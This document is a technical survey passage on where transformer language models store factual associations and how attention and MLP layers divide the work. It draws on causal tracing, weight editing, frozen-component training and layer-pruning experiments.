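Tokens still carry separate content even at the most compressed layer. Eliasof replaced the vectors of one candidate answer with those of a different answer of the same length and left all other positions unchanged. In about 10% of cases, the replacement became the model's top choice. Repeating the layer-by-layer measurement with pairwise cosines, and without the first token, would show whether MLP layers draw token vectors together or mainly make one of them longer.

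## Where facts and word associations are stored and looked up

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" does not contain "Apple", so a model that completes it correctly must have the association somewhere in its weights. Both attention and MLP layers have matrices that could hold it, so the architecture alone does not show which layers do. The usual account is that MLP layers store such knowledge and attention retrieves it.

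### One prompt in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts of this kind in a 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

In their account, early MLP layers add many facts about Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the last token of the name. Causal masking keeps "is owned by" out of this vector, so the model cannot yet pick out the relevant fact. Information about "is owned by" then reaches the final position. In the upper layers, heads attend from the final position to "Music" and write "Apple".

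To find out when the information moves, Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. They blocked 9 consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could cross in the next. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other positions reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The effects came in the same order when the sentence mentioned the relation before the subject.

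To see what the subject's vector contains, they applied the logit lens to it and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the output of ten early MLP layers to zero at this position lowered the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

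For the last step, Geva and colleagues checked whether each layer's output at the final position most favoured the token that became the model's answer. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of the prompts, and at least one MLP layer did for 31.3%. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the final position could not attend to the subject. It also fell by up to half when the heads received the subject's vector from an early layer, before the MLP layers had finished adding to it.

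The heads therefore depend on what the MLP layers write. But they do more than pass on the most prominent token, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector but first in the attention output. One explanation is that the vector contains a feature such as "owned by Apple", which the logit lens does not decode as "Apple" and which the head converts into "Apple". The head would then only fetch the fact. Another is that the head's own weights link Beats Music to Apple, in which case the head stores at least part of the fact.

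### The case for MLP layers

The idea that MLP layers store knowledge goes back to 2020. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* treated each neuron's input vector as a key that detects a pattern in the text, and its output vector as a value that predicts what comes next. Graduate students tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles by looking at the 25 text prefixes that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. They found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the prefixes often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

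The evidence about the values was weaker. The researchers compared the top token of each output vector with the word that followed in the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but leaves most neurons unexplained. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it, so a fact may be spread over many neurons. Researchers still use this description of MLP layers, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

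These patterns were mostly phrases and topics. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores facts about named subjects, using a kind of activation patching they called causal tracing. They first ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run, they added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". They then repeated the noisy run while restoring a single internal value from the first run, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

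Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention outputs recovered more than restoring MLP outputs did.

Meng and colleagues also restored the subject's whole vector at a low layer. This had little effect when they held the later MLP outputs at their noisy values, but holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not reduce the effect nearly as much. They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

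As a further test, they changed facts by editing a single MLP layer. Their method, ROME, treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$ (the neuron activations for the subject) into a value. To make the layer return a new value $v$ for this key, it computes

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it means the edit disturbs other memories only slightly. On a standard benchmark, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

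Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the success of the edits does not confirm the tracing results. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. ROME worked well at all of them except the last, with an average score of 99% at layer 6, its default. At that layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

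An edit can evidently override a fact no matter where the original is stored. Successful edits therefore no longer support the causal tracing results, though those results still stand. Causal tracing measures which activations carry information about the answer. It shows that MLP outputs at the subject matter most in GPT-2 XL, but it does not identify which weights store the fact.

### Associations in the weights of heads

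Geva and colleagues looked for facts directly in the attention weights. They multiplied token embeddings by each head's OV matrix and read off the ten highest-scoring tokens. In 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2's attention had produced the answer, and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, and the most frequently used heads each held hundreds of mappings.

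This test applies the head to raw embeddings, bypassing the MLP layers, so it is fairly direct evidence that heads store associations. However, embeddings already contain some of the same information. Before any layer had run, an average of 19% of the top 50 words for the best single token of a subject's name were related words in GPT-2, and 29% in GPT-J. A head that roughly copies its input could therefore pass such a test for a subject whose name is already close to the answer.

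Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied what heads extract in Pythia-2.8b. They measured each head's direct effect on the logits at the final position, and split it according to the token the head was attending to. For a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found three kinds of head:

- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their effect on the answer from "The Colosseum" as from the rest of the sentence. They write facts about the Colosseum, whatever the question is.
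- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They attend to "is in the country of" and favour many countries, with no special preference for Italy.
- Mixed heads take substantial contributions from both.

MLP layers at the final position behave like relation heads and favour countries in general. No single component has to pick out the answer, because their effects on the logits add. Suppose that subject heads raise the logits of Italy and ten other facts about the Colosseum by 6, and that the other components raise the logits of Italy and thirty other countries by 6. Italy then has a logit of 12 and the other forty candidates each have 6, which gives Italy 91% of the probability among them.

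The subject heads write facts about the subject even when those facts are irrelevant to the prompt. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head promotes "basketball". One such head, in layer 22, promotes basketball for basketball players but doesn't promote other sports for anyone else.

To examine these heads, Chughtai and colleagues combined each head's OV circuit with the matrix that produces the logits, and applied the result to the subject's vector. This linear readout turns Michael Jordan's vector into "basketball". But the vector comes from the middle of the model, after MLP layers have already added facts about Jordan, so the basketball head seems to convert a "plays basketball" feature into the word rather than store a list of players. These results show that heads extract facts, but not whether they also store them.

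The role of early attention may differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention outputs also had a large effect. Zeroing those attention outputs made the model produce far fewer words related to the subject. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers.

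Their other test suggests the opposite. When they restored the subject's vector in Qwen2.5 1.5B but kept the most important MLP layers at their noisy values, the effect fell by 84%. Doing the same to the most important attention layers reduced it by only 8%. Choe and colleagues consider this test unreliable for attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

Fetching could also explain the Qwen results. Names often consist of several tokens, and early attention has to bring "Space" and "Need" to the position of "le" before an MLP layer there can recognise the Space Needle. Removing early attention would then destroy recall even if the MLP layers stored every fact. Repeating the experiment with single-token subjects would help rule this out. Choe and colleagues list subject tokenisation among the possible reasons for the differences between models.

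### How many associations a matrix can hold

The matrix $\sum_m w_m u_m^{\top}$, which could store a head's word pairs such as "small" and "large", stores one pair per dimension if the input directions $u_m$ have to be at right angles. It can store many more if they only have to be nearly so. Suppose that all the input and output directions are random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Given the input $u_i$, the matrix scores a candidate output $w_k$ as

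$$w_k^{\top}\Big(\sum_m w_m u_m^{\top}\Big)u_i = \sum_m (w_k\cdot w_m)(u_m\cdot u_i).$$

For the right output, one term equals 1. The other terms are mostly products of two random cosines, each about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so their product is about $1/d$. With $N$ pairs, these terms have random signs and add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The right output scores highest as long as this sum is well below 1, which allows $N$ to approach $d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 pairs, a typical wrong score is about 0.1 and the largest is usually a little over 0.4.

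*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, a $d \times d$ matrix can store about $d^2$ associations and an MLP layer with $m$ neurons can store about $md$. In its experiments, trained memories scaled the same way when required to reach 99% accuracy. The proof for a simple sum like the one above requires a slightly stronger condition, that $d^2$ be much larger than $N(\log N)^4$, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026).

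A value matrix is a linear map, so it can be a memory of this kind, and it can hold about as much per parameter as an MLP layer. Storage capacity is therefore no reason to think that heads hold no facts. A standard block does have more parameters in its MLP layer, about $8d^2$ compared with $2d^2$ in its value and output matrices, which suggests that the MLP layer can hold roughly four times as much.

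An MLP layer can look up sets of facts that a linear map cannot. A linear map applied to the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector returns the sum of two separate answers, one for each vector. As in the example of bananas and tomatoes, such a sum cannot get all four facts right if one person was born in France and died in Spain and another was born in Spain and died in France. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an MLP layer that returns the third element of a fact when given any two of its subject, relation and attribute. The layer uses three neurons for each possible pair of subject and attribute.

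Heads can get around this limit if the relation determines which heads attend to the subject. One head could then store birthplaces in its value matrix and another could store places of death, and the attention patterns would determine which fact is retrieved.

### Why training puts word pairs in MLP layers

Simple word associations don't need a nonlinearity at all. Given "to", a model can predict "the" from the frequency of that word pair alone. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes how one matrix can hold a whole table of such frequencies:

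$$W_F = \sum_{v}\sum_{u} \log \pi(u\mid v)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(v)^{\top}$$

Here $\pi(u \mid v)$ is the probability that token $u$ follows token $v$, $w_E(v)$ is the embedding of $v$, and $w_U(u)$ is the direction that raises the logit of $u$. Either an attention layer or an MLP layer could learn this matrix, so we have to look at training to explain why the MLP layer usually does.

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 characters with one special "trigger" character. In each sequence, the trigger is followed half the time by a target character, which differs between sequences, and half the time by a noise token that is always the same. Every sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict what comes next. The model can learn the trigger and noise token as a fixed pair, but it has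 to find the target earlier in the sequence, as an induction head would.

The trained model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP layer, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The MLP layer therefore held the association between the trigger and the noise token. The second attention layer had learned to attend to earlier target tokens that followed the trigger and to ignore noise tokens in that position. The model learned the noise before the target.

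To explain the order, Chen and colleagues analysed the first step of training in a simplified model with one head and a linear feed-forward layer, both starting at zero. The feed-forward layer receives the last token, which is always the trigger, so its updates from different sequences reinforce each other. At first, the head attends equally to all positions, so it receives an average of the whole sequence. If there are $N$ ordinary characters, each makes up about $1/N$ of this average. The dot product of two such averages is about $N \times 1/N^2 = 1/N$, so what the value matrix learns from one sequence contributes little to the next.

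After one step, the feed-forward layer's preference for the noise token is proportional to $\alpha$, the frequency of noise, and the head's is proportional to $\alpha/N$. A higher learning rate for the head would make up for the weaker signal but also magnify the random variation between sequences. The number of sequences needed for a reliable update is small for the feed-forward layer but grows with $N$ for the value matrix. Chen and colleagues also prove that once the feed-forward layer has learned the noise, the next update to the QK matrix favours the target over the noise token.

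This separation depends on having a feed-forward layer. Without one, the value matrix learned both tasks. It stored the noise association in a single weak direction, which the researchers could remove to leave only the correct target. The experiment therefore supports the view that the division of labour results from how training proceeds, and it agrees with the capacity proofs that attention can store associations when necessary.

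They looked for the same pattern in Pythia-1B by simplifying some of its MLP matrices with LASER, which keeps only the strongest directions of a matrix. For "Madrid is located in", this lowered the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. At one training checkpoint, across 100 indirect object identification prompts, the correct name was 2.3 times as likely as "the" before the change and 12.3 times as likely afterwards. Pythia learned to predict "the" within about ten training steps, long before it could solve either task.

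These ablations show that the discarded parts of the MLP matrices promoted generic words. They don't show that attention stores the fact about Madrid, since most MLP layers may still contain it. Chen and colleagues count factual recall as reasoning from context, because the model must combine "Madrid" with "located in", while Geva and colleagues count it as retrieving stored knowledge. The two accounts are compatible if MLP layers hold both generic and factual associations and the model needs attention to select the factual ones.

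On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, LASER helped some models when the prompt contained one or two worked examples. Phi-3's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 66.1% with one example. With the standard eight examples, all three models tested did slightly worse, so the discarded parts also contain something useful.

### Memorising random sequences

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied storage without language by training transformers to memorise 100,000 random 100-bit sequences. Since the next bit follows no rule, a model can predict it only by recognising the sequence and recalling how it continues. The models stored about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

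After 40,000 training steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones. The models forgot the first set but learned the second faster than they had learned the first. The largest one-layer model memorised some new sequences after seeing them once. The researchers call this meta-memorization, and they wanted to know which part of the model had learned something reusable.

The one-layer models have an attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. A hybrid that combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights from just before the switch predicted the first set of sequences better than chance, although the final model had forgotten them. The old MLP weights must therefore have contained information about those sequences, and the new attention weights were still similar enough to the old ones to make some of it accessible.

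The researchers then gave the model 1,000 unfamiliar sequences and trained linear probes to tell them apart. Probes on the attention output reached over 80% accuracy early in training and kept improving, while probes on the MLP output stayed well below 50% and later got worse. Most heads attended to fixed positions regardless of the sequence. They seem to provide the MLP with a stable description of the beginning of a sequence, which the MLP turns into a prediction.

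To test whether better descriptions help with storage, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly copied the model during training, froze each copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on new sequences. The copies learned more when the probes could tell sequences apart more easily. This supports the idea that attention learns a general way of describing sequences and that the MLP stores particular sequences.

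However, the task makes this result more likely. The next bit depends on a combination of many earlier bits, so the model needs a nonlinear step after attention collects them. In a one-layer model, only the MLP can provide that step. By contrast, a large language model has attention heads above its MLP layers, and many facts are simple pairs that a value matrix could hold.

### Separating storage from retrieval

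In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the evidence best supports the view that early MLP layers supply most of the information about a subject and later heads select what the prompt asks for. The results on raw embeddings suggest that heads also store some associations, but do not show how many. Blocking attention or zeroing MLP outputs cannot show where a fact is stored, because recall fails whether the removed component stored the fact or only helped to find it.

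A better test would be to swap weights between two models that have learned conflicting facts. One could train two copies of the same partly trained model on texts that are identical except for the owners of many invented companies, such as Apple in one text and Sony in the other. One would then combine each copy's MLP weights with the other's attention weights. If the MLP layers store the facts and heads only fetch them, both hybrids should give the answers their MLP weights were trained on. If the heads' value and output matrices store the facts, the hybrids should give the answers those matrices were trained on.

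Each hybrid in this test would have to choose between two specific answers, so the result would not depend on whether accuracy stays above chance, as it did for the hybrid that Nguyen and colleagues built. Facts that both copies learned in the same form would serve as a control for damage from the exchange. The conflicting facts would have to be part of a long stretch of ordinary training, because a short round of fine-tuning might put them where normal training would not. ROME can write a new fact into almost any layer of GPT-J, which suggests this could happen.

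## What happens when one component is frozen, removed or replaced

If attention and MLP layers do different jobs, damaging one should impair different abilities than damaging the other. Training a model without a working component shows what the rest of the network can learn to do. Removing the component after normal training shows what the model used it for. These results can differ because a model may rely heavily on a component that it could have learned to do without.

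### Training with frozen or random parts

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, trained small Llama-style models in which some weights kept their random starting values. They compared a standard model with three variants:

- Frozen-QK fixes the query and key matrices and trains everything else. Its attention patterns still depend on the text, because the model computes them from token vectors that training can change.
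- Frozen-MLP fixes all the MLP matrices. Its MLP layers still apply a nonlinear function, but a random one.
- MixiT, short for "Mixing Transformer", replaces the attention pattern with a random matrix that never changes. Each position receives the same mixture of positions whatever the text says. The weights in the mixture sum to one, but some are negative. Training still adjusts the value matrices and the MLP layers.

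The table shows accuracy, except in the last two rows, which show the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. A dash means the researchers report no result.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT | Frozen-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% | – |
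| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% | – |
| Memorising random pairs (small model) | 100% | 69% | 67% | 19% |
| Retrieving a value by its key | Solved at all lengths | Worse at 40 pairs | Poor from 20 pairs | Solved at all lengths |
| Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 | – |
| Educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 | – |

Retrieval needs attention that depends on the input. The model is given a list of random key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must output the matching value. The matching value's position varies, so a fixed mixture cannot single it out. Language modelling also needs input-dependent attention. On Wikipedia text, MixiT's perplexity was about 42, compared with 16 for the standard model and 22 for Frozen-QK.

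Addition does not need input-dependent attention, probably because each digit always appears in the same place. The MLP layers can learn to separate a fixed mixture. Giving MixiT more heads, and therefore more random mixtures, improved its accuracy on addition and parentheses.

The moderate version of the division of labour predicted most of these results. If attention only has to deliver the digits, any method that preserves them should work. The arithmetic circuits in trained models also rely on heads that attend to the same position on every prompt. The clustering view fits the results less well, because MixiT was the best of the three models at classifying reviews even though its attention weights don't depend on how similar two tokens are.

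Frozen-QK did surprisingly well at language modelling and formed induction heads. Its query and key matrices compare random directions of the residual stream, so the embeddings and value matrices presumably learned to write features in directions that those matrices would match. Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer with random, frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs if it has enough heads. The proof does not extend to MixiT, whose mixing step is linear. These results support the view that the network can redistribute work, since other weights compensated for most of what the query and key matrices normally learn.

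The memorisation result is weaker evidence that MLP layers store associations than it appears, because freezing the MLP layers left only half of the parameters trainable, while freezing the queries and keys left 92%. At 9 bits for each of the 262,144 pairs, Frozen-MLP lost about 5 bits per frozen parameter and Frozen-QK lost about 11. Dong and colleagues also conclude that the two components work together in memorisation, because training the queries and keys raised capacity by more than the additional parameters could explain.

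The most direct test of whether MLP layers need training to compute would have been Frozen-MLP on addition, but that result is missing. A related experiment suggests that they don't. A two-layer "random transformer", in which only the embeddings and the output matrix are trained and all the attention and MLP layers stay random, learned to add ten-digit numbers perfectly. Random neurons evidently supply enough nonlinear functions for the trained embeddings to use, so freezing an MLP layer does much less damage than removing it.

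Depth makes a random transformer worse. With 8 layers, its accuracy on addition fell to 24%, while MixiT still scored 100% with 16 layers. On Wikipedia text, the covariance between different tokens' final vectors was 25 times as large in a 32-layer random transformer as in a 2-layer one. The clustering view and Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas's earlier proof of rank collapse both predicted this. MixiT avoids the problem because its designers chose the scale of the random mixing to keep token vectors apart.

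### MLP layers that see only the current token

In an ordinary transformer, an MLP layer can respond to "Nobel Peace" because attention has already copied "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed this possibility. They trained models in which every MLP layer reads the token's original embedding instead of the current residual stream. With $H_\ell$ for the vectors entering block $\ell$ and $H_0$ for the embeddings, a block computes

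$$H_{\ell+1} = H_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(H_\ell) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(H_0).$$

The MLP layers now add the same vectors at "Peace" in every text. After training, one can compute their outputs once for each token in the vocabulary and store them in a lookup table. Only attention (and the final conversion to probabilities) can still respond to combinations of words.

The researchers trained these models and standard ones on 50 billion tokens of web text.

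| Model | Total parameters | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737 million | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| Standard | 265 million | 23.2 | 32.2 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 20.9 | 27.3 |

Losing the context raised MemoryLLM's perplexity by 12% on C4, a collection of web pages, and by 18% on Wikipedia text, compared with a standard model of equal size. MemoryLLM still did better than a standard model about a third of its size. The gap between the equal-sized models narrowed with longer training.

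If language modelling depended mainly on MLP layers that compute on what attention has gathered, this design should have done much worse. The result fits better with the view that either component can do the other's work, because the heads are the obvious candidates to take over the missing computation, though nobody has yet shown that they do. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, many of which are easy, so it could hide a complete failure at tasks like addition, where the moderate claim was always strongest.

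To close the gap, Jaiswal and colleagues gave part of the MLP layer access to the residual stream again. In the best-performing version, this part had three eighths of the layer's parameters, and the rest remained a lookup table. With 1.2 billion parameters in total, this version nearly matched a standard model of the same size. Access to context therefore helps, but a standard transformer seems to give more parameters that access than necessary.

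They describe the restored part as a linear module. If it really has no activation function, the result is stronger evidence against the moderate claim, because a linear map of the gathered information was enough and no neuron had to respond to a combination. But the restored part has as many parameters as three square matrices, which could also make up a small gated MLP. If it is a gated MLP, the result would show only that a smaller nonlinear layer is enough.

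To test what a trained MemoryLLM uses its lookup tables for, the researchers also halved the output of every MLP layer. Accuracy fell from 36% to 11% on LAMBADA, from 52% to 32% on the science questions of ARC-Easy, and by at most 4 percentage points on four tasks they classify as reasoning. They conclude that the MLP layers matter more for recalling information than for reasoning.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In LAMBADA, the task is to predict the last word of a passage, and its designers chose passages where people need the whole text to guess that word, so it is an odd example of recalling stored facts. On Winogrande, one of the reasoning tasks, the model started at 52% on questions with two options, where guessing would give 50%, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. PIQA, which covers everyday physical situations, is a better example because accuracy started at 70%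 and fell only to 68%.

### Giving every layer the token as well

An ordinary MLP layer has to recognise the current token from a vector that many layers have already changed. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, argues that this is a weakness for tokens that appear in similar contexts, such as "1847" and "1849" or the names of two painkillers. In a standard billion-parameter model, the vectors of such tokens stayed very close together through most of the layers.

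An MLP layer then has difficulty producing different outputs for them. Suppose the two vectors are a distance $\delta$ apart and the layer can stretch distances by at most a factor of $L$. Its two outputs differ by at most $L\delta$. If the correct outputs should be a distance $C$ apart, at least one output is wrong by $(C - L\delta)/2$ or more. This is a less extreme version of the problem with merged tokens in the clustering theory.

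TIDE keeps the standard attention and MLP layers and adds several embedding tables. At each layer, a small router uses the residual stream to set how much of the token's entry in each table to add. It can also add almost nothing.

With 24 tables, the average score of a billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 63.7%. At 3 billion parameters, eight tables raised the score from 67.2% to 68.3%. The gains were largest for rare tokens. In a billion-parameter model with eight tables, the loss fell by 0.70 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) in the rarest of ten frequency groups and by 0.07 in the most common. The router also learned to use the tables more for rare tokens.

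However, the 24 extra tables take up 3.15 gigabytes at 4 bits per number, or about 6.3 billion additional parameters. The improvement could come from this extra storage as much as from easier access to the token. Two tables alone gave an average of 62.6%, but they also add parameters, so a standard model with the same number of added parameters would be a fairer comparison.

The view that MLP layers partly serve as a memory for individual tokens predicted that such tables would help. TIDE does not test whether MLP layers also compute on gathered information, because its MLP layers can still do so. Together with MemoryLLM, it suggests that some of what ordinary MLP layers do is closer to looking up a token than to computing on its context.

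### Replacing attention with its average

MixiT and MemoryLLM could adapt to their modified components throughout training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) examines what a normally trained model uses attention for by replacing each head's output with the output expected from the tokens alone.

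They first ran the model on a large body of text. For each head, they recorded the average attention $\bar a_{st}$ that a token $s$ gives to a token $t$ when $t$ is present, and the average vector $\mu_t$ that the head reads from $t$. For a new text, the prediction rescales these averages so that they sum to one over the tokens present:

$$\hat a_{st} = \frac{\bar a_{st}}{\sum_{t'} \bar a_{st'}}, \qquad \hat z_s = \sum_t \hat a_{st}\,\mu_t$$

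This version is for texts in which no token occurs twice. If a head usually gives "coffee" a weight of 0.4 and "the" a weight of 0.1, and no other token in the text gets any weight, the predicted weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The prediction depends on which tokens are in the text but not on their order. Adler and colleagues call it a mean field, after a method in physics that replaces many individual interactions with their average.

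The replacement was tested on three Pythia models at 19 points during training. For about the first 100 training steps, it changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, although the loss fell by more than three nats over those steps. The difference between the loss with and without the replacement began to grow around step 128 and rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, as induction heads formed. By the end of training, the three models had similar losses with the replacement, even though the larger ones did better without it. Most of the larger models' advantage therefore came from how they used the particular context.

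The early result agrees with Chen, Bruna and Bietti's explanation of why MLP layers learn common word pairs first. At that stage heads spread their attention almost evenly, so a token attracts attention mainly by occurring often. Neither the division of labour nor useful clustering is present in the heads from the start. (The replacement applied only when the current token was one of the 1,000 most frequent, which covers 65% of positions.)

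In fully trained models, the cost depended strongly on the kind of text. The table shows by how many nats the loss rose.

| Prompt | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, then a repetition of some of them | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Five examples of a task, then a new question | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary text | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Random tokens without repetition | −0.8 | 2.0 |

A model needs the particular context to predict the first two kinds of prompt, so these large losses are expected whether heads route information or compute on it. The last row is a control, because its next token is unpredictable. Gemma's loss rose by 2.0 nats even there, nearly as much as on ordinary text, so the replacement also does damage that has little to do with lost context.

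MixiT's loss on Wikipedia text was only about 1 nat higher than the standard model's, even though its mixing ignores the text. The mean field uses information about which tokens are present, yet it raised GPT-2's loss on ordinary text by more than twice as much. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but the direction makes sense, since MixiT's other layers had learned to work with fixed mixtures and GPT-2's had not.

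Adler and colleagues then averaged each GPT-2 head's output over all texts with the same current token, and ranked the 144 heads by how far these averages differed from the predictions. The top twenty included three induction heads and five name-mover heads, two of them backups. Five of the top seven were early heads that carry information about position, which token frequencies cannot supply.

Previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads ranked near the bottom. They carry out the early steps in the circuits for induction and indirect object identification, so a low rank does not mean that a head is unimportant. A previous-token head is hard to predict in any single text because the mean field ignores order, but its average output is predictable because it matches the usual frequencies of word pairs. Duplicate-token heads are predictable because each token always attends to copies of itself.

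A low rank also doesn't mean that a head only moves information. Detecting a duplicate requires a comparison, but the result depends only on which two tokens are compared, so a table of averages captures it. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku should behave differently, because their attention to a newline depends on how full the line is, even though the newline token is the same each time. The ranking separates general rules from context-dependent behaviour, and both can involve copying and computing.

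The departures from the mean field can have two causes. If $a_t$ is the actual attention to a token and $v_t$ the vector the head actually reads there, then

$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (a_t - \hat a_t)\,v_t \;+\; \sum_t \hat a_t\,(v_t - \mu_t).$$

The first sum is large when the head attends to unexpected places. The second is large when earlier layers have added unusual content to the tokens the head would normally attend to. In induction heads, the first sum was larger, as expected of heads that choose a position by matching. In name movers, the second was larger, which means much of what distinguishes their output depends on earlier layers. The usual description of attention as transport fits name movers better than induction heads.

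Averages also let Adler and colleagues compare how nonlinear attention and MLP layers are. They predicted how each token's average vector changes from layer to layer in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 14B. Using average attention caused little error at each step. Most of the error came from applying the MLP layer once to the average vector instead of averaging its outputs over many texts. The moderate claim predicts this result, but the result covers only average vectors, and averaging hides most of the context-dependent work that heads do.

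### Removing whole layers

Engineers remove ("prune") layers to make models cheaper to run. They usually choose the layers whose output vectors are most similar to their input vectors, and these tend to be late in the model. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results for Mistral 7B, which has 32 blocks. Removing eight attention layers lowered the model's average accuracy across several tasks from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight MLP layers lowered it to 53.4%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, its accuracy stayed above 60% with twelve attention layers removed but fell below 30% with four MLP layers removed.

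The moderate claim predicted this pattern. Once the relevant information has reached the final position, later attention layers should have little left to do, while MLP layers still have to turn that information into an answer. Yan found the same pattern for sums in Llama 3 8B.

However, accuracy does not capture everything the removed layers did. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models and tested them on eight datasets. Even where accuracy stayed stable, the models' confidence often predicted less well whether their answers were correct. Standard methods for finding which words influenced an answer also became less reliable.

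Multiple-choice questions may depend less on late attention layers than other tasks do. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested *E5-Mistral*, a version of Mistral that turns a whole text into one vector for search. Removing 16 of its attention layers reduced its search scores almost to zero on several datasets, while removing 16 MLP layers left it moderately effective on many. The idea that attention gathers information can explain this reversal, because representing a whole text in one vector depends more on gathering than choosing between A and B does.

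Long chains of reasoning are another hard case, because the model has to keep looking up what it has already written. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, removed about 1.5 billion parameters from Qwen3-14B in several ways. They tested the pruned models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and science questions (GPQA-Diamond). "Trimming" means making layers narrower instead of removing them.

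| What they removed | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.2% | 62.3% |
| Whole attention layers | 0% | 0.7% |
| Parts of attention layers | 0% | 1.3% |
| Whole MLP layers | 0% | 17.5% |
| Parts of both | 43.3% | 53.2% |
| Parts of MLP layers | 62.2% | 55.4% |

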